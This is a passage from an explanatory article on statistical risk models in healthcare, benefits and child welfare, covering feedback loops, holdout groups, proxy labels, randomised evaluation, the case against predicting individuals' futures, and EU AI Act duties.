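Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention. It works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, the team has to adjust for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, using methods such as the separate models and weights described earlier for selective data. The approach needs more data and computation than an ordinary risk model, and it can mislead if doctors acted on something the records omit. For example, if doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look very ill, and the records don't show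 how ill they looked, the drug may wrongly appear dangerous.

Such a mistake could harm patients, which is an ethical reason for caution. But an ordinary risk model doesn't avoid the question of treatment effects, because it leaves doctors to assume that patients at the highest risk benefit most, which was false in the radiotherapy example. A team can show doctors both risks with their margins of error and let them choose. If the predicted benefit of a treatment changes a lot from one version of the model to the next while the treatment stays the same, feedback may be the cause.

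In the heart-attack example, the 40% estimate also goes out of date, because soon there are no recent untreated patients to check it against. The model needs some cases that its scores did not influence.

### Keeping a holdout group

A holdout group provides those cases. The hospital chooses some patients at random, gives them the usual care without calculating a score, and trains the next model on their data. These patients still get treatment when their doctors think they need it, so the new model estimates the risk under usual care.

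A larger group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without a score. If n people out of N are in the group, the total cost is:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm with a score trained on n people. Suppose 3% of 100,000 people have the event without a score.

| Holdout group | Event rate with the resulting score | Total events |
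|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 2,604 |
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 2,335 |
| 20,000 | 2.2% | 2,360 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years and used artificial data resembling the original. The best holdout group had 10,271 women (2.6%), which gave an expected 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia in the whole population. A second estimation method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size made little difference. For a typical simple model, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times as large needs a group only 10 times as large.

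One objection to a holdout group is that the hospital withholds a useful score from some patients to improve predictions for others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives spread the harm across everyone. If the hospital never updates the score, it becomes outdated, and if the hospital retrains it on treated patients, the score underestimates their risk. They prove that, under their assumptions, both alternatives do more harm than a holdout group in a large enough population.

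This reply is strong when usual care is good and the condition is mild, but weaker when a missed case can be fatal. A lower total does not help a woman who would have received aspirin if she had been given a score. The researchers accept that in some settings leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and that hospitals must then accept less accurate updates. In other settings, a hospital can choose a new group to go without scores for each update and let doctors order extra tests for anyone they are worried about.

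Doctors may also apply what they learned from scored patients to the holdout group, which would hide part of the model's effect. Assigning whole teams of doctors to work with or without scores reduces this problem. There is a feedback loop if people with similar inputs have clearly different outcomes in the two groups. In the heart-attack example, the rate would be 40% in the holdout group and 20% among scored patients.

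### Acting at random

A team can more actively collect the missing outcomes by making some decisions at random, as in the loan approvals described earlier. A hospital can also randomise treatment among patients close to the threshold. If the team records each person's chance of getting each action, it can weight the results to represent everyone, as Ensign and colleagues did for patrols.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test to run before anyone trains a model. The institution gives each case a random prediction of 0 or 1, acts on it, and checks whether the outcomes differ between the two groups. If the event has probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, each group needs roughly this many cases for a test at the 5% level:

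N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

This gives about 40 cases per group for rates of 40% and 20%, and about 4,570 for rates of 40% and 38%. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many cases. A negative result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that there is no feedback. The simple version also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, so it could miss feedback when a prediction helps some people and harms others.

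Choosing actions at random costs money in lending and can kill patients in medicine. Nobody could justify telling doctors at random that a patient won't recover. People usually defend randomising as fair when experts don't know which action is better, but that limits it to cases near the threshold or with low stakes. Results from those cases may not hold for people with very high or very low scores.

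A hospital can also run a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen wards or care teams see the model's genuine scores and others do not. The researchers then compare the two groups' patient outcomes. van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

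If randomising is impossible, a team can compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, who should be similar apart from the action. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that change while in use. For example, a patient with a 12% risk might be treated if they arrive early in the study, when the threshold is 10%, but not if they arrive later, when it is 15%. The analysis has to account for the effect of earlier patients' outcomes on later thresholds. The result is the effect of assigning treatment by the score, which is smaller than the effect of the treatment itself if some patients assigned to treatment don't receive it.

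### Monitoring while outcomes are delayed

A model that predicts events over the next year has no complete outcomes during its first year in use. If the team retrains every three months, it may replace the model several times before it can judge the first version. The earliest outcomes can also mislead. If customers report half of all frauds within 30 days, a true fraud rate of 2% will look like 1% in last month's data. The team should wait until every case has had the same time for an outcome to appear.

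In the meantime, many teams monitor the inputs and scores for changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and delays of 30 to 180 days. Monitoring always detected changes that affected the inputs, but it missed changes in the relationship between inputs and fraud when the inputs stayed the same. A treatment loop can cause the kind of change that monitoring missed, because the same sorts of patients keep arriving and only their outcomes differ.

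Waiting for outcomes keeps a harmful model in use longer. A team can limit the harm by starting with few patients, agreeing in advance when to stop, and checking early outcomes such as deaths within a week. But early outcomes are also proxies, and the treatment may affect them differently from later ones. Once the outcomes arrive, several patterns suggest a feedback loop, but each has another possible explanation.

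| Pattern after deployment | Loop it suggests | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring people who got treatment have fewer events than predicted | Self-defeating | The original scores were too high |
| An established risk factor counts for less after each retraining | Self-defeating | Usual care has improved |
| Scores for similar people swing up and down between versions | Self-defeating, with a threshold | The training samples are small |
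| A group's predicted survival and its treatment rate fall together | Self-fulfilling | The treatment really does not help the group |
| AUROC rises while patients do worse | Self-fulfilling | The mix of patients has changed |

The holdout group helps separate these explanations. If usual care has improved, heart attacks will fall in that group too. If they fall only among scored patients, treatment prompted by the model is probably preventing them, and retraining on those patients would remove the warnings that led to it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. When clinicians follow them closely, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a reason to use the model more widely.

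## Deciding whether the model should be used

An agency can choose the best label available, correct for missing outcomes and keep a holdout group, and its scores may still partly reflect how people end up in its records. It then has four options:

1. Deploy the model as planned, because the remaining error is too small to change many decisions.
2. Deploy it for a narrower purpose that the proxy fits.
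3. Collect better data first, such as an audit sample.
4. Not predict, and decide by a fixed rule, a lottery or staff judgement instead.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that teams discuss a series of questions about validity when they decide whether to build a tool, and record the discussion. These questions help teams choose among the four options.

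| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proxy fit a useful purpose, even if it isn't the original one? | Consider using the model for that purpose | Collect better data or don't predict |
| Could an affordable audit change the decision? | Collect the data first | Decide on the evidence there is |
| Does a high score bring help that people can refuse? | Some error is tolerable | Require evidence about the target itself |
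| Can the agency find wrong scores and undo their effects? | Deployment is easier to defend | Don't attach penalties to the scores |
| Does the agency have the staff and money to act on the scores? | Test the whole programme | Don't build the model |
| Does the model do better than current practice and a simple rule? | Consider deploying it | Keep the simpler method |

Waiting for better data also delays any benefit from the model. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model would prevent 5 serious harms a month and a 30% chance that its proxy is so misleading that the model would cause 10 a month. Deploying it at once for five years would prevent a net 30 harms on average. If the agency spent the first six months on an audit that settled the question, then deployed the model only if it helped, it would prevent 189 on average. But if the chance of a misleading proxy were only 2%, deploying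 at once would prevent 282 and waiting would prevent 265. This assumes that the agency would never notice the harm without an audit, which is realistic when all its records have the same gaps.

### Help, penalties and appeals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls for a stronger justification when a system imposes a burden, when the consequences are severe, and when people have no alternative. A student whose high score brings an offer of tutoring can decline it, but a claimant whose score stops a benefit payment may be unable to pay the rent. A defendant can't choose another court the way a job applicant can try another employer. The line between help and burden is not always clear, since the health-cost algorithm only offered help but still harmed the sick patients it passed over.

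Appeals are better at catching wrongful penalties than missed help. Someone whose payments stop knows something has happened, while a patient left off a list for extra care may never find out the list exists. Even for penalties, appeals reveal only some errors. Suppose an agency wrongly penalises 300 people, and 20% of them appeal and win. The agency corrects 60 errors and leaves 240 in place. To estimate how many it has missed, it would have to review a random sample of the people who didn't appeal.

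*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) identifies the lack of explanations and appeals as a root cause of harm from automated decisions, especially accusations of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, such a system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Wang and colleagues add that proper explanations and reviews take up much of the time that automation is supposed to save. An agency should therefore count this time when it compares a model with its current method.

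### Fraud and honest mistakes in British benefits

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud. Coston points out that this proxy also counts honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm made more errors for some age and disability groups than for others.

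The proxy alone could produce such a difference. For example, two groups could each have 10,000 claims and the same rate of fraud, but one group could make more honest mistakes because its claims are more complicated.

| | Simple claims | Complicated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Honest mistakes | 800 (8%) | 1,800 (18%) |
| Any inaccuracy | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Share of inaccurate claims that are fraud | 20% | 10% |

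If group membership is the only useful input, a model calibrated to the label scores complicated claims twice as high as simple ones. At a threshold of 15%, the department would investigate all the complicated claims and none of the simple ones. It would catch half the fraud and investigate 9,800 people who had committed none.

The same scores are suitable for finding claims with mistakes. The department could easily defend using them to decide whom to ask to check their details, while continuing to pay those claimants. To predict fraud, it would need a label that separates fraud from mistakes, but past investigations cover only selected claims. It could instead investigate a random sample of claims thoroughly. If 2% of claims were fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 cases, which is too few to train a model but enough to estimate roughly how much of the recorded inaccuracy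 is fraud.

### The argument against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues use the term predictive optimization for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. Software that sends patrols to places, like PredPol's, falls outside the definition. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they collected 47 possible examples, then chose eight consequential systems to study closely, including COMPAS and Impact Pro. They looked for seven flaws:

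- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The proxy may differ from the target.
- The training data may not match the people the system will score.
- Some social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- The system may work worse for some groups in ways that technical fixes can't remove.
- People may have no way to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

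They report concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They argue that the gap between proxy and target matters more here than in most social science because the decisions concern individuals. A researcher who estimates an average can tolerate errors that would be serious for one person.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the developer should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, and they provide 27 questions for the developer to answer. At present, civil society groups usually have to prove harm after deployment. The 2023 draft calls these systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract published in 2024 makes the narrower claim that they fail on their own terms.

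The eight systems are a weak basis for a claim about all such systems, because the researchers picked them for their importance and documentation. Some of the evidence comes from similar applications, and finding a flaw doesn't reveal how much harm it does. The argument about the burden of proof is stronger, because developers have the data and can run the tests, while the people affected often can't see their own scores. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning, but a later outside study measured 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

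An agency that decides not to predict still needs a way to choose. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, fixed categories, or enough funding that nobody has to be turned away. A lottery for places in a training course would also provide unselected outcomes for any later model. A lottery would be unacceptable for bail, where people expect the court to treat like cases alike.

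### Comparison with human decisions

Without a model, somebody still has to judge who is dangerous or deserving. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) collects evidence that people do this badly. In one study, judges in New Jersey estimated the risk of reoffending for 960 defendants, and their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the records showed 20 years later. In another, judges in Louisiana imposed sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

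People also learn from proxies. A judge hears about released defendants who are arrested again but not about offences the police never discover. A judge's reasoning is also harder to examine directly than a model's. An auditor can give a model the same case twice with one detail changed, while a judge may not know what influenced a decision. In a passage quoted by Chicago Booth, Kleinberg, Ludwig and two co-authors call human cognition "the ultimate 'black box'". Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that algorithms are easier to improve than the people who make these decisions.

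According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, many of the tools now in use are no more accurate than people or have no effect on decisions, and some have introduced new problems, such as secret formulas that defendants can't challenge. They blame weak regulation and poor construction. Developers ignore goals that the label leaves out, overlook missing outcomes and fail to plan for how staff will respond to the scores.

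Both sides therefore agree that many existing systems are bad, but they disagree about whether better design can fix them. If the problem is a faulty proxy, that depends on whether something closer to the target can be measured. Hospitals could replace costs with measures of illness, but courts have no record of undetected offences, so even a better-designed model would predict re-arrest rather than reoffending.

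The comparison with human decisions must also use the target, or at least several outcomes. If an agency uses arrest records to compare its staff with a model of arrests, the model has an advantage because it was built to predict them. The bail study partly addressed this problem by checking several other recorded outcomes. A biased model can also affect every case in a state, rather than one judge's caseload. Its errors are more consistent than a judge's and so easier to find, but only if someone has the data and the authority to look for them.

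### Judging the programme by its effects

Liu and colleagues would evaluate the model as part of a programme that includes its staff, budget and services. The evaluation should compare what happens to people under that programme with what would happen under the agency's alternative, such as ranking people by fixed categories. An accurate model can fail this test if nobody acts on its predictions. In one large pilot, some caseworkers could see a model's predictions of which job programme would help each unemployed person most, but they largely ignored its recommendations.

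Georgia State University ran a six-year randomised trial of an advising programme that used student data. The programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, so about 14 students had to receive it for one more to graduate. If it cost, for example, $1,000 per student, each extra graduate would cost about $14,000, and the university could compare that with other ways to spend the money.

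The trial tested advising and data together, so it can't show how much the data contributed. To find out, the university could give all advisers the same amount of time, but have some use the model's predictions to choose which students to contact and others use a simple rule, such as a fall in grades. If both groups of students did equally well, the university could drop the model and keep the advisers.

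An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system for schools found weak effects or none. A poor proxy probably doesn't explain this, since schools record who graduates. The two results suggest that a school system should decide what help it will offer before it pays for predictions. They don't prove that advising made the difference, because they come from different kinds of students and different study designs.

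Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, interviews Ben Green, whose book *Algorithmic Realism* came out in 2026. Green also wants algorithms judged by what they do in use. As a young data scientist, he worked on a model to help the city of Memphis decide which run-down properties to repair or demolish. The city couldn't afford to act on the results, and the software stopped working soon after handover because the city lacked the staff to maintain it. In a talk also titled *Algorithmic Realism*, Green recommends diagnosing the problem and considering possible reforms before deciding whether prediction has a role. In Memphis, that might have led the team to look at the repair budget first.

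Testing the model's effects doesn't avoid the proxy problem, because someone has to choose which effects to measure. An average benefit can also hide harm to a minority. Some objections don't depend on results. Narayanan, for example, notes a long-standing debate about whether the state should lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed. A trial also exposes people to the model, so an agency needs some evidence that the proxy is sound before starting one.

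### Child-welfare screening

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, the source of the hotline data described earlier, have used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The target is danger to the child, but the label is a court-ordered removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A removal usually indicates serious concern, but it also depends on whether the county investigates, what the caseworker notices and what the judge decides.

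The inputs raise a similar problem. The county uses records of public services, which contain less about families who can pay for private treatment, so a high score may partly reflect contact with those services. The county told Fortune (2023) that it used data related to disabilities because they can help predict removal. They would help if disability were linked to danger, but also if the agency were quicker to remove children from disabled parents. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which a disabled couple allege that the agency took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are individual people, and the ruling did not decide whether the allegation is true.

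Racial disparities seem to have narrowed since the county began using the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than about White children, and 6 points more likely when the risk scores were the same. The tool reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, where the system recommends an investigation by default but a supervisor can overrule it.

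The study's evidence about children's safety is weaker. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer false positives and false negatives for both groups, but they define an error by whether the child was later removed from home. If the county overlooks danger in some families, the children stay at home and count as correctly screened out. Two of the three researchers also helped develop the tool.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool against an outcome that the child welfare agency doesn't control. In a randomised trial with 4,681 children in Colorado, teams of social workers could see the score for some families but not for others. The label was again removal from home, but the trial measured harm with hospital records. Children in families whose scores were visible had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about the same share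 of reports in both groups, roughly 30%.

The teams considered more than the score when deciding which children to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through old records and left more time to discuss the current allegation and recent changes in the family. In the researchers' simulations, workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by about half, but these changes were not statistically significant by the usual standards. Only 4% of the children were Black.

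This trial is the best evidence here that a model with a flawed label can still help. It is a strong reason not to reject a tool for its proxy alone, although hospital records miss abuse that never leads to medical care. The result also depends on how people used the tool. Scores were advisory, and workers had information the model lacked, so the trial doesn't support automatic investigations or a default like Allegheny's.

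Other agencies may see smaller effects. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high or very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they rarely changed their decision, and often said that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context.

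Oregon dropped a predictive tool inspired by Allegheny's and replaced it with Structured Decision Making, a standard guide that many other agencies use, PBS reported. The replacement needs testing too, because a written guide can also count past contact with services as a sign of danger. The Colorado trial supports using an advisory score with a similar design, introduced at random so that the agency can measure its effect on hospital admissions. The trial gives less support to a tool that sets the default decision.

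### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including many that decide on public benefits, hiring or credit. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which comes close to requiring a measurement model. A developer who uses inaccurate claims as a proxy for fraud would have to write that assumption down, but the article doesn't specifically require an audit sample to test it.

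Developers must also examine their data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. A model retrained by hand once a year may not count as one that keeps learning, but its developer would still have to examine the data for biases. Neither article mentions holdout groups, but keeping one would help a developer show that a feedback loop is under control.

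These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agency that buys a system before they apply can put the same requirements in its contract.

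### Minimum evidence to ask of a developer

An agency can ask for this evidence before it signs a contract. The last column gives the safest response if the developer can't provide it.

| Subject | Minimum evidence | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Written definitions of the label and the target, with the known differences between them | Don't deploy |
| Fit to the target | Results on a random audit sample, by group, or a range of results under stated reporting rates | Collect data first, or use the score only to predict the recorded outcome |
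| Missing outcomes | The number of cases without outcomes and the results under worst-case assumptions | Don't use the score for kinds of people whose outcomes are missing |
| Comparison | Performance against current staff decisions and a simple rule, on the same cases | Keep the current method |
| Effects | A trial or staged introduction, judged by an outcome the agency doesn't control | Run a limited pilot |
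| Errors | A working appeal process and a random review of people who didn't appeal | Attach no penalties to the score |
| Retraining | A log of scores and actions, and a source of outcomes free of the model's influence | Don't retrain on the new records |
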